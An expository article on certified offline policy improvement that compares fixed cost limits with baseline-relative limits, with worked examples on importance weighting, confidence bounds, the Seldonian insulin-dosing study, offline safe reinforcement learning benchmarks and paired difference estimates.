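# Baseline-relative and fixed cost limits in certified offline policy improvement

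## Logged data, cost limits and certificates

Certified offline policy improvement is a branch of machine learning that aims to replace an existing decision rule with a better one when nobody may try the new rule first. A clinic, an advertiser or a chatbot developer already decides by some rule and keeps records of what followed. An algorithm must use those records both to propose a new rule and to provide statistical evidence that it will not cause too much harm, expense or rule-breaking. "Too much" can mean more than a stated number or more than the existing rule causes now. These two limits require different amounts of data and protect against different things.

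Most of the work is in reinforcement learning, the study of algorithms that learn from rewards how to make a series of decisions. In the usual online form, the algorithm acts, observes the result and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed dataset instead. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) gives the standard reason for working offline, which is that experimenting can be costly, dangerous or impractical.

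### Policies, costs and logs

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Each action brings a reward, which people want to be high, and a cost, which they want to keep low. The expected cost, J(π), is the average total cost of running π for one episode, such as a day of insulin doses or a single chatbot reply.

As Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, a cost is mathematically a reward with a minus sign. Separating the two is useful in practice because people want as much reward as they can get, whereas cost only has to stay within a limit.

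The baseline is the policy already in use. Usually it also produced the logs, the fixed set of recorded situations, actions, rewards and costs.

Suppose that each decision takes a single step and offers two actions. Action A causes harm 8% of the time and action B 18% of the time, and each harm counts as a cost of 1. The baseline plays B with probability 0.2, so its expected cost is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.10. A new policy plays B with probability 0.1, so its expected cost is 0.09, which makes it safer by an average of one harm per hundred decisions. The analyst does not know the harm rates, but has the logs and each policy's probabilities of playing A and B.

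### Estimating a policy's cost from another policy's records

The logs record what happened under the baseline, but the analyst wants to know the cost of a new policy that has never run. Importance weighting estimates this cost from the logs. It weights each record by the probability of its action under the new policy, divided by the probability of that action under the baseline.

| | Chance of harm | Baseline's probability | New policy's probability | Importance weight |
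|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.125 |
| Action B | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost | | 0.10 | 0.09 | |

Write b(a) for the baseline's probability of action a, and c(a) for the average cost of that action. One line of algebra shows that the weighted costs average out to the right answer:

Σ b(a) × [π(a) / b(a)] × c(a) = Σ π(a) × c(a) = J(π)

We expect 1,000 records from the baseline to include about 800 A's with 64 harms and 200 B's with 36 harms. The raw harm rate is 0.10, and the weighted rate is (64 × 1.125 + 36 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.09.

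The cancelling works only if the baseline sometimes takes every action that the new policy would take. Coverage is the extent to which the logs contain those actions, and no weight can make up for an action that never appears. The analyst also has to know b(a), and Satija and colleagues assume the analyst does. If nobody recorded these probabilities, the analyst must estimate them, which adds further error.

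For decisions with many steps, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) defines the weight as the product of such ratios, one per step. The weights of different records diverge quickly as the number of steps grows. If the ratios in the table applied at each of 20 steps, a record with A at every step would have a weight of about 10.5, and a record with B at every step would have a weight of about one millionth. A few records then dominate the average, and the estimate becomes very noisy.

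Even in the one-step case, an estimate of 0.09 is not yet evidence, because another thousand records would have given a different figure. An upper confidence bound adds a margin for this. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use the following one:

upper bound = sample mean + t × s / √m

Here m is the number of costs in the sample, s is their standard deviation, and t is a value from Student's t distribution that grows as the accepted chance of error shrinks. With 1,000 weighted costs from the example and a 5% chance of error, the bound is about 0.105.

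This formula assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples but almost never exact. Hoeffding's inequality requires only independent records and a known range for each weighted cost (here 0 to 1.125), but it gives a looser bound, about 0.134 on the same thousand records.

In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh compared several methods for computing 95% lower bounds on the mean of a skewed distribution, using 100,000 trials and samples of 20 to 2,000. The bound from a concentration inequality, in the same family as Hoeffding's, was never wrong. The t-test's error rate rose towards the permitted 5% as the samples grew, and that of a bootstrap method, which resamples the data, stayed near 5% throughout. A long right tail helps with lower bounds, which are used for reward, but hurts with upper bounds, which are used for cost. A sample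 that misses the rare large values has both a low mean and a low standard deviation, so the t-based upper bound can fail more than the permitted 5% of the time.

### The two requirements

Write π̂ for the policy that an algorithm returns after processing the logs. A fixed limit, d, is a number that someone sets in advance, and the requirement is:

Pr( J(π̂) ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ

A baseline-relative limit puts the baseline's own expected cost in place of the number, plus a slack ζ, the amount by which the new policy may be worse:

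Pr( J(π̂) ≤ J(baseline) + ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

In both lines, δ is the failure probability, the accepted chance that the procedure returns a policy that breaks its limit. A certificate is a statement, computed from the logs, that the procedure meets one of these requirements.

Current work on offline safe reinforcement learning often uses a fixed cost limit without specifying the probability of meeting it. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a feasible policy as one whose expected cumulative cost does not exceed a threshold. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses a similar definition and also limits how far the new policy may drift from the one that produced the logs. Neither definition contains a δ, so a certificate has to add the probability that the policy meets the cost limit. Chittepu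 and colleagues include this probability in their work on language models, with a fixed tolerance for the average harmfulness of responses.

Galesloot and colleagues state the relative requirement in terms of reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value must be no lower than the baseline's minus ζ. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh use the word "baseline" differently, for a number that the user picks, so their 2015 guarantee is fixed rather than relative.

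A returned policy either breaks the limit or does not, so the "Pr" must refer to something else that is random or unknown. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) use the frequentist reading, which treats the logs as random. If the whole dataset were collected afresh many times and the same algorithm were run on each version, at most a share δ of those runs could return a policy that breaks the limit. Satija and colleagues use a Bayesian reading. They hold the logs fixed, treat the environment as the unknown, and ask how probable it is, given those logs, that the new policy does well enough.

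The frequentist guarantee applies to the whole procedure, so the number of policies it tries matters. An algorithm that tests many candidates on the same logs, each with error probability δ, and returns the best one that passes can wrongly certify a policy with probability as high as δ times the number of candidates. A sound procedure has to account for this and be able to return "no solution found" when no candidate passes.

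δ, which is easy to mistake for the rate of harm, is the accepted chance that the returned policy exceeds the limit. In the example, d = 0.10 permits ten harms per hundred decisions, and δ = 0.05 allows a 5% chance that the policy does worse than that. Both requirements also assume that the future resembles the period of the logs. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh warn that the guarantee is only approximate when it does not.

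### The insulin-dosing study

The best-known demonstration is the 2019 study by Thomas and colleagues, published in *Science*, and its requirement was baseline-relative. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too much of it drives blood sugar dangerously low (hypoglycemia), and too little leaves it too high (hyperglycemia). A bolus calculator recommends the dose by a formula with two personal settings, CR and CF:

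dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

Each day, the initial policy drew both settings at random from a range that a physician might propose. This variation was necessary because a patient who used the same pair of settings every day would have produced logs with no information about any other pair.

The patient was adult#003, simulated in T1DMS, a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials in pre-clinical testing. The patient ate three meals a day, of random size and at random times, and each day made one record. The reward penalised blood sugar above or below 108 mg/dL, twice as heavily when it was below. The cost, which the authors call the prevalence of low blood glucose, counted only blood sugar below 108 mg/dL and grew with the square of the shortfall, so a minute at 54 mg/dL added about twice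 as much as a minute at 70. The algorithm had to keep this cost at or below the initial policy's, with no slack and δ = 0.05.

The algorithm chose among 27 candidates, each covering a patch that made up a quarter of the initial range of settings. A candidate picked settings inside its patch four times as densely as the initial policy did, and never picked any outside it. With the variant of importance weighting used here, each candidate's estimate was therefore an average over the days whose settings fell inside its patch, roughly a quarter of the logs. A correction from a rough model of the patient then removed some of the noise. The algorithm computed an upper bound on each candidate's cost and a lower bound on the initial policy's, giving each of these 28 bounds an error allowance of δ/28. It kept a candidate only if the candidate's upper bound did not exceed the initial policy's lower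 bound, and returned the candidate with the highest predicted reward among those it kept.

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials. The algorithm sometimes returned a new policy with as little as one month of data, and always did with about five months. It never returned a policy that raised the prevalence of low blood sugar. A near-identical algorithm without the constraint returned a new policy every time, and when data were scarce that policy often made low blood sugar more prevalent, even though the reward penalised it. So a penalty in the reward cannot replace a certificate. Zero failures in 200 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, well below the permitted 5%.

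The guarantee also required little extra data in this case. The unconstrained algorithm needed roughly 75 days of data before 95% of its policies avoided increasing the prevalence of low blood sugar, and the constrained algorithm began to return policies frequently at about the same point.

Smaller runs of 32 trials varied the constraint. When the cost was the share of time at or below 70 mg/dL, the algorithm needed more data, probably because far fewer readings contribute to that measure. When the constraint forbade any increase in high blood sugar, the algorithm returned no solution in every trial. This was correct, because a check had shown that each of the 27 candidates either broke this limit or lowered the reward. Across all ten adults in the simulator, the failure rate stayed well under 5%.

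This is good evidence that the method can work with realistic amounts of data, though it comes from a simulator and a short list of candidates. Thomas and colleagues warn against using the algorithm in a clinic in its current form. They call algorithms with such guarantees "Seldonian", but this one only "quasi-Seldonian", because it relies on the t-test's assumption of normality. In 2021, Satija and colleagues extended the framework to logs with several rewards and costs. In 2025, Chittepu and colleagues applied it to language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

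### Who supplies the number

In the insulin study, nobody had to decide how much low blood sugar is too much. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the researchers' plain-language account, explains that the user of such an algorithm could instead look at past traces of blood sugar and mark the ones that contain hypoglycemia, without knowing which settings cause it or how common it is. If a day with hypoglycemia scores 1 and any other day scores 0, the relative requirement is that such days do not become more frequent, and their current frequency comes from the logs. Likewise, the operator in the two-action example can require "no more harm than now" without knowing that the present rate is 0.10.

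A fixed cost limit requires more knowledge than a baseline-relative one, because someone has to know the thresholds beforehand. Satija and colleagues see this as the major limitation of the constrained formulation.

The American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee (2024), in *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia*, recommends that people who wear continuous glucose monitors spend less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL (less than 1% for older adults) and less than 1% below 54. The initial policy in the insulin study kept the simulated patient at or below 70 for 1.02% of the time. Under the 4% goal alone, a new policy could have more than tripled that figure and still passed, whereas a relative limit on the same measure would have allowed no increase. For a patient who now spends 6% of the time below 70, the fixed limit is stricter, because it would reject a policy that brings the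 figure to 5.9% and a relative limit would accept it. Galesloot and colleagues point out that a relative guarantee depends on a baseline that people merely assume to be safe.

In other fields, no outside body has published a cost limit, and a fixed limit may not be meaningful on the scale used to measure cost. Chittepu and colleagues learn their cost function from pairs of chatbot responses in which one response is labeled "more harmful". Training uses only the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding a constant to every score would fit the labels equally well. A tolerance of zero therefore does not by itself correspond to any particular level of harm. A relative limit avoids this problem because subtracting the baseline's cost from the new policy's cancels the constant.

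## Certifying that cost stays below a fixed limit

When someone can supply a meaningful number, a fixed limit is simpler to test than a baseline-relative one, because the new policy's cost is the only unknown. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas et al., 2015) sets out the standard procedure for reward, with a floor that performance must stay above. For cost, the floor becomes a ceiling, and the procedure is as follows.

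1. Split the logs, with one fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Weight the cost of each test episode by the candidate's importance weight.
4. From those weighted costs, compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected cost, with error probability δ.
5. Compare the bound with the limit d.
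6. Return the candidate if the bound is no higher than d. Otherwise return "no solution found".

Any learning method can supply the candidate, because the test limits the damage that a bad choice can do. It still helps to search with the test in mind. The 2015 algorithm uses the training set to predict the bound on the test set. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If none are predicted to pass, it picks the one with the best predicted bound.

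With few episodes, this search overfits, finding a policy that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. The remedy in the 2015 paper is to mix the candidate with the initial policy, using a weight chosen by cross-validation within the training set. At a weight of 0.5, the mixed policy takes an action between 20% and 70% of the time if the initial policy takes it 40% of the time.

Chittepu and colleagues use the same split and single test for their language models.

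### Why only one candidate

Suppose that 100 candidates all cost slightly more than the limit, that each has a 5% chance of passing, and that their tests are independent. The probability that at least one passes is then 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Tests on shared records are not independent, so the actual probability is usually lower, by an unknown amount.

The insulin study dealt with this by dividing δ among 28 bounds, which made each bound wider. The 2015 algorithm instead searches only the training set. It then runs one test at the full δ, however many policies it considered, on records that had no influence on the choice.

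The drawback of splitting the logs is that learning uses only one fifth of them and the bound uses only the other four fifths. The test set can also be validly used only once. An analyst who gets "no solution found", adjusts the candidate and tries again on the same records has tested two policies, and chose the second using information from the first test.

*SNPL* (2025) describes a newer algorithm that avoids the split by learning and testing on the same logs. It adds random noise to each candidate's bound and to the pass mark, so that the shortlist depends only slightly on any single record, and then corrects the bounds of the shortlisted policies. If none passes, it returns the baseline. Its safety guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds in the limit as the logs grow, but not necessarily for 500 or 5,000 records.

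*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead weakens the requirement to a limit on expected loss. A procedure that returns a policy with cost 0.05 in half of its runs and one with cost 0.15 in the other half meets a limit of 0.10 on average, but exceeds it in half of its runs.

### Three bounds on the same records

Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of computing the bound. The first is a concentration inequality from a companion paper, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. For n weighted rewards it gives

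lower bound = mean − s × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Any weighted reward above the cap c counts as c, and the mean and standard deviation s are computed from the capped values. The algorithm sets aside a twentieth of the records to choose the cap. A low cap keeps a few very large weights from dominating, and the lower bound stays valid because capping can only lower the mean.

The second bound uses the t-test, and the third uses the bootstrap, which computes the mean of each of 2,000 resamples and takes a low percentile of those means, corrected for bias and skew. Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm "safe" with the first bound and "semi-safe" with the other two, whose error rates can exceed the permitted level.

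They compared the three on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They used δ = 0.05 and averaged over 100 trials. With 50 recorded episodes, the concentration inequality never let a new policy through. With 900 it certified improvements, and adding the cross-validated mixing cut this to 400. The t-test needed fewer episodes than the inequality, and the bootstrap needed the fewest. Given 5,000 episodes, all three led to an optimal policy. (A repeated version of the algorithm, which collects fresh data with each new policy, did better still for the same number of episodes.)

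These are old results on a small problem, but the ordering of the three bounds should carry over to other problems with skewed weights. However, the floor in these experiments was an estimate of the initial policy's performance, and the test treated that estimate as exact. In the two-action example, an estimate of the baseline's cost from 1,000 records has a standard error of about 0.0095, which is almost as large as the difference between the two policies. A policy can therefore pass a limit set this way and still be worse than the baseline.

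### How many records a limit needs

In the same example, the new policy costs 0.09 and its weighted costs have a standard deviation of about 0.286. A one-sided 95% normal bound on n test records is, on average,

0.09 + 1.645 × 0.286 / √n

Setting this equal to d gives the number of records at which the average bound just meets the limit:

n = (1.645 × 0.286 / (d − 0.09))²

At that sample size, the policy has only about an even chance of passing, because the estimate is above 0.09 in half of all samples. Raising the chance to 80% requires a sample about 2.3 times as large.

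| Limit d | Gap to the true cost | Test records for an even chance | Test records for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.03 | about 246 | about 563 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | about 2,220 | about 5,060 |
| 0.095 | 0.005 | about 8,870 | about 20,250 |
| 0.085 | below the true cost | never | never |

These counts cover only the test set, so if one-fifth of the logs is used for training, the full logs must be a quarter larger than the counts. The gap affects the amount of data needed far more than anything else the analyst can choose. Halving the gap quadruples the data needed, while tightening δ from 5% to 1% only doubles it.

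For a limit of 0.10, the bounds that avoid the normal assumption need at least 3.5 times as much data as the one that relies on it, even though the weights in this problem are mild. The concentration inequality (written as an upper bound, with no cap and a largest weighted cost of 1.125) needs about 7,860 records for an even chance of certification, and Hoeffding's inequality needs about 18,960.

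A fixed limit applies equally to new policies and to the baseline, the policy already in use. The baseline's cost is 0.10, and its own records need no weighting, so their standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The baseline needs about 2,435 records to have an even chance of passing a limit of 0.11. If the limit is 0.10, equal to its cost, it fails about 95% of the time no matter how long the logs are. An operator who uses the baseline's cost as the limit, to require "no worse than now", is therefore setting a test that the baseline would almost certainly fail. A paired estimate avoids this by comparing two policies record by record on the same logs, without estimating either cost alone.

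### Rare harms

The normal bound fails when harm is so rare that the logs contain none. Every logged cost is then zero, so the standard deviation is also zero and the formula gives an upper bound of zero, which no amount of harmless data can justify.

If the baseline's true harm rate is p, the chance of n harmless runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The exact 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. After 300 harmless runs, the bound is about 1%. Certifying a limit of one harm per thousand runs takes about 3,000 runs if none causes harm, and about 4,740 if one does.

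A policy whose true rate of harm is below the limit can easily fail certification. If the rate is one in 2,000, half the limit, the policy has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a harm.

For a new policy, the number of harmless records needed also grows with the largest importance weight, w. If the new policy takes no action that the baseline never takes, it can cause harm at most w times as often as the baseline. In the one-step example, w is 1.125, so the number needed rises from 3,000 to about 3,370. With the same ratios at each of 20 steps, w is about 10.5, and certifying a limit of one harm per thousand episodes requires about 31,600 harmless episodes.

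### Poor coverage and long horizons

Large weights come from actions that the new policy takes often and the old one rarely took. If the old policy had played action A only 10% of the time instead of 80%, each record of A would carry a weight of 9, and certifying a limit of 0.10 would take about 17,400 records instead of 2,220. If the old policy had played A 1% of the time, the weight would be 90 and the requirement about 175,000. The new policy and its true cost are the same in all three cases, so the requirement changes only because the logs differ.

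When an action is missing from the data, importance weighting underestimates the new policy's performance, as Thomas and colleagues note. Underestimating reward only makes a lower bound too cautious, but underestimating cost is dangerous because the true cost may exceed the limit. If a policy plays A with probability 0.9 and an untried action C with probability 0.1, the weighted cost is 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072 whatever C does, while the true cost could be as high as 0.172 if C always causes harm.

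The fix is to score harmlessness, 1 − cost, and put a lower bound on that. Missing actions then count as certain harm. In the example with C, average harmlessness comes out at 0.828, which implies a cost of 0.172, the worst case. Capping large weights also requires scoring harmlessness, because a cap on weighted costs would hide harm. In the two-action example, however, scoring harmlessness raises the standard deviation from 0.286 to 0.38, so certifying a limit of 0.10 takes about 3,910 records rather than 2,220.

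Long episodes cause the same problem even when coverage is good at every step. As a rough rule, n weighted records carry as much information as n divided by the average squared weight. The two policies in the example differ by only 0.1 in the probability of choosing each action, and their average squared weight is 0.9²/0.8 + 0.1²/0.2 = 1.0625 per step. Over 20 independent steps it becomes 1.0625^20, or about 3.4, so 1,000 weighted episodes carry as much information as about 300 unweighted ones. Over 100 steps it becomes about 430, and the same 1,000 episodes carry as much information as two or three.

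### What current methods do with a fixed limit

Most recent work on offline safe reinforcement learning deals with far longer episodes than that. It instead trains a policy to respect the limit, runs it in a simulator, and reports the average cost. The usual benchmark is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which has 38 tasks with logged data from simulated robots and driving. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode does not exceed the limit.

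The methods use the limit differently. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents B2R, which discards every logged episode that exceeded the limit, relabels the rest as if each had started with a cost budget equal to the limit, and trains a sequence model to imitate them. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) presents O3SRL, which subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and adjusts the size of the penalty throughout training.

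FOCAL, the method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, learns which states still allow the policy to avoid every future violation. It pursues reward in those states and tries to limit violations elsewhere. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first minimises cost, then raises reward while penalising any renewed rise in cost. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) selects whole logged episodes that look safe and trains a policy to copy them.

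| Method | Year | Limit on cost per episode | Tasks within the limit | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2R | 2025 | average over three limits | 35 of 38 | theorem that assumes accurate cost prediction |
| O3SRL | 2025 | 5 | 8 of 8 | theorem on approximate optimality |
| FOCAL | 2026 | 5 or 10 | 26 of 26 | none on the policy's cost |
| LexiSafe | 2026 | set per task | 12 of 12 | bound with unknown constants |
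| Certified safety curation | 2026 | 20 or 25 | 12 of 15 | certificate on the training data |

The rows are not comparable with one another because the tasks and limits differ, but they do show progress. Chemingui and colleagues found that the Constrained Decision Transformer, a well-known method from 2023, stayed within a cost limit of 5 on only two of eight tasks. B2R still fails on three tasks in which a robot has to circle inside a narrow safe zone. Su and colleagues attribute these failures to the data, in which high reward nearly always comes with high cost.

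But an average under the limit is weak evidence about any one policy. Most of these figures come from three training runs with 20 episodes each. Chemingui and colleagues report an average cost of 0.68 times the limit on the DroneRun task, with a standard deviation of 1.18 across the three runs. Costs cannot be negative, so one run must have cost about twice the limit and the other two about zero. Likewise, FOCAL averaged 0.65 on CarGoal2 with a standard deviation of 1.10, so one run must have cost about 1.9 times the limit. Both tasks count as safe, but someone who trained a single policy would have had a one-in-three chance of getting one that cost about twice the limit.

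Results for the same method also vary between papers. In the FOCAL comparison, FISOR, a 2024 method that aims for zero violations, stays within a limit of 5 on every Bullet-Safety-Gym task, with 0.00 on BallRun and 0.55 on DroneRun. Chemingui and colleagues measured 1.28 and 2.52 on the same two tasks with the same limit. Differences in code or tuning may explain the gap, but a certificate is supposed to rule out such surprises.

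### Theorems and certificates

Three of the papers prove theorems that sound close to a certificate. Su and colleagues bound the probability that an episode stays within budget:

Pr(cost ≤ limit) ≥ 1 − exp(−(m − σH)² / (2HC²))

Here H is the number of steps, C is the largest cost of a step, m is a safety margin and σ is the model's average error in predicting the cost of each step. Nobody estimates σ from the logs. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail in unfamiliar states, which are the main worry with any policy that has never run.

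Chemingui and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best trade-off between reward and cost, up to the error of the learning algorithm it uses. The size of that error is unknown in a given application. The theorem also applies to an average over all the policies produced during training, whereas the practical version returns the last one.

The bound in Yang and colleagues comes closest in form. With high probability, expected cost is at most the limit plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. Nobody can compute this term from the logs, because it contains an unspecified constant and a coverage coefficient that, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, may be difficult to estimate. The bound applies to the policy after the cost-minimising phase, before training for reward changes it. The amount of data it requires grows with the fourth power of the effective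 horizon. At the discount factor in their experiments, 0.995, the horizon is 200 steps and its fourth power is 1.6 billion.

In principle, anyone could run the 2015 test on a policy from one of these methods, using held-out logs. But the papers treat the policy that produced the logs as unknown, so the importance weights have no denominator. The episodes also run to hundreds of steps, and at that length the weights are useless even for similar policies. Chemingui and colleagues avoid estimating costs from another policy's records because they consider such estimates highly unstable.

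Haroon and Fleming do provide a finite-sample certificate, but for an easier claim. Their method learns a safety score from comparisons of short clips, then asks a judge whether each of 200 randomly drawn episodes went over budget. It tests a series of cut-off scores in a fixed order from strict to lenient, each at the full δ of 0.1, and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad cut-off only if it passes the first bad one in the series, which happens with probability at most δ. The fixed order therefore avoids the need to divide δ among the tests, as testing a single candidate does in the 2015 algorithm.

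On 4 of 15 tasks, the method could guarantee that at most 25% of the selected episodes exceeded the cost limit. When Haroon and Fleming retrained the Constrained Decision Transformer on the certified episodes from those four tasks, it stayed within the limit in all 36 runs. It had exceeded the limit on two of the tasks when trained on all the data. The guarantee is therefore useful, but it does not directly bound the policy's cost. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes exceeded the limit of 20, but the policy that copied them cost 58.9 per episode. Even copying only episodes within the limit produced policies that exceeded it on 3 of the 15 tasks.

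Haroon and Fleming also compute an upper bound on the expected cost of the finished policies, and for 10 of the 15 tasks this bound is below the limit on every training run. The method needs no importance weights and avoids coverage problems, but it requires episodes run under the new policy. These are easy to collect in a simulator, but collecting them in a clinic would mean using the uncertified policy on patients.

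*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) also certifies a finished policy using an independent batch of validation data, similar to the 2015 test set. Its limit applies to the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold, rather than to expected cost. A policy that has zero cost in 60% of episodes and twice the threshold in the other 40% has an average cost of 0.8 times the threshold, so it would count as safe on DSRL despite exceeding the threshold in 40% of episodes.

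## Certifying that cost is no higher than the baseline's

An operator who wants a new policy to do no more harm than the baseline needs to know only the difference between their costs. The operator can often estimate this difference from the baseline's logs far more precisely than the new policy's cost itself. If the logs contain more harm than usual, the estimates for both policies rise together, and most of the error cancels in the subtraction.

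### The paired estimate

Let w be a record's importance weight and C its cost. The weighted cost wC averages out to the new policy's expected cost. Because the baseline produced the logs, the plain cost C averages out to the baseline's. Subtracting one from the other within each record gives

wC − C = (w − 1)C

The paired estimate is the mean of (w − 1)C over the logs, and its expected value is J(π) − J(baseline). A policy passes the zero-slack test if the upper confidence bound on this difference is no higher than zero. With slack, the bound may be as high as ζ. As with a fixed limit, the simplest valid procedure is to choose one candidate on a training set and test it on the remaining records.

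If the new policy equals the baseline, every weight is 1 and every term is zero, so the estimate is exactly zero for any logs. The estimate becomes noisier as the two policies differ more.

In the two-action example, the records look like this:

| Record | Share of the logs | Weighted cost, wC | Difference, (w − 1)C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A, harm | 6.4% | 1.125 | +0.125 |
| Action B, harm | 3.6% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
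| Either action, no harm | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.286 | 0.0995 |

With the normal bound and δ = 0.05, the number of test records for an even chance of passing is

n = (1.645 × 0.0995 / 0.01)² ≈ 268

The paired test needs about 610 records for an 80% chance of certification. A test against a fixed limit at the baseline's cost of 0.10 needs about 2,220 records for an even chance. The gap is 0.01 in both tests, so the paired test needs fewer records only because its standard deviation is smaller. It still needs fewer if we drop the normal assumption and use the concentration inequality, which requires about 1,630 records for the paired test and 7,860 for the fixed limit.

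The fixed-limit test needs less data than the baseline-relative test once d exceeds about 0.119, a limit that would allow 19% more harm than the baseline causes now.

The insulin study also used a relative limit, but it compared separate bounds on the two policies instead of using a paired test. With δ split equally between the two bounds, that method would need about 13,200 records in the two-action example, roughly 50 times as many as the paired test.

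In *Δ-OPE*, Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024) worked out the paired estimate for recommender systems, including the case where a third policy produced the logs. In that case, C is multiplied by the difference between the two policies' probabilities of the action, divided by the logging policy's probability of it. This version is useful when the baseline nearly always takes the same action, because its own logs contain little data on the alternatives.

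In one of their simulations, the true difference between two policies was 0.005. Paired confidence intervals could detect this difference, but separate intervals for the two policies never did, because they overlapped in every setting.

They also learned two policies for a short-video platform with over 160 million monthly users. One maximised a lower bound on its own reward and the other a lower bound on its improvement over the existing policy. In live tests, the 95% intervals for the gain in the target metric were 0.04% to 0.27% for the first and 0.14% to 0.32% for the second. These intervals overlap, so the evidence that pairing helps to learn better policies is weaker than the evidence that it helps to compare them.

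### When pairing reduces the noise

The variance of the paired difference is

Var(wC − C) = Var(wC) + Var(C) − 2 Cov(wC, C)

so pairing helps when Var(C) is smaller than twice the covariance. For a yes-or-no cost this condition becomes very simple, because C is 0 or 1 and therefore C² = C. Provided that the logs cover the new policy's actions,

Var(C) = J(baseline) × (1 − J(baseline))

Cov(wC, C) = J(π) × (1 − J(baseline))

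The variance that pairing removes is therefore

(1 − J(baseline)) × (2J(π) − J(baseline))

This reduction in variance is positive exactly when the new policy's cost is more than half the baseline's. In the example, the variance falls by 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072, from 0.0819 to 0.0099.

A policy that never causes harm is the other extreme. Its weighted cost is zero on every record, so subtracting C only adds the baseline's noise. Pairing makes the test worse only in cases like this, where the improvement is so large that a few dozen records are enough for either test.

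The same idea speeds up A/B tests, in which a company runs each policy on a share of its users. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) notes that when both policies would take the same action, the outcome adds noise but no information about which is better. The usual analysis ignores this overlap and compares the two groups' averages. With users split equally between the two policies in the example, it would need about 9,300 users for a 50% chance of showing the improvement. Weighting each outcome by the difference between the two policies' probabilities cuts that to about 350.

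Long episodes remain a problem. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) notes that the few trajectories on which two policies differ dominate the variance of such estimates. In the formula for a yes-or-no cost, the variance that pairing removes depends only on the two costs, while the variance of the weights grows with every step. If the example's probability ratios apply at each step, about one episode in ten causes harm, and harm is nearly unrelated to the weight, pairing removes a little over a quarter of the variance in 20-step episodes but less than 1% in 100-step episodes.

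### Corrections, and what they assume about missing actions

Subtracting a constant β from every cost can reduce the noise further:

(w − 1)(C − β)

The average of w − 1 is zero when coverage is complete, so the expected value does not change. Jeunen and Ustimenko derive the β that minimises the variance, which is the average of (w − 1)²C divided by the average of (w − 1)². In the example, β is 0.01 / 0.0625 = 0.16, and the number of records falls from 268 to about 225. The corresponding correction for a fixed limit has no effect in this example because its best constant is zero.

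*Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods* (2026) presents the corrected estimate as the offline counterpart of the ordinary difference in means from an A/B test. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) replaces the constant with a prediction for each situation and action. The estimate stays unbiased however wrong the predictions are, as long as they come from earlier data and the logging policy has some chance of taking each action on which the two policies differ.

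When that last condition fails, β is in effect the assumed cost of every untried action. Suppose the new policy gives probability 0.1 to an action that never appears in the logs. The average of w − 1 is then −0.1 rather than zero, so the correction adds 0.1 × β to the estimate. Leaving the correction out assumes that untried actions are harmless, and using the constant that minimises the variance in the example assumes that they are harmful 16% of the time.

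The cautious choice for a yes-or-no cost is β = 1, which treats every untried action as certain to cause harm. In the example, where nothing is missing, this raises the number of records required from 268 to about 1,420. An analyst who has checked the coverage can avoid this increase.

### Mixing with the baseline and copying it

A cautious operator might run the new policy only some of the time. Let λ be the probability of using the new policy, with the baseline used otherwise. The mixture's importance weight is 1 + λ(w − 1), so its paired difference is

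λ(w − 1)C

Both the improvement and the standard deviation shrink by the factor λ, so their ratio stays the same, and so does the number of records needed for a zero-slack test. In the example, a half-and-half mixture still needs 268 records. For a fixed limit of 0.10, the same mixture raises the requirement from 2,220 records to about 9,000, because the gap halves and the noise hardly changes.

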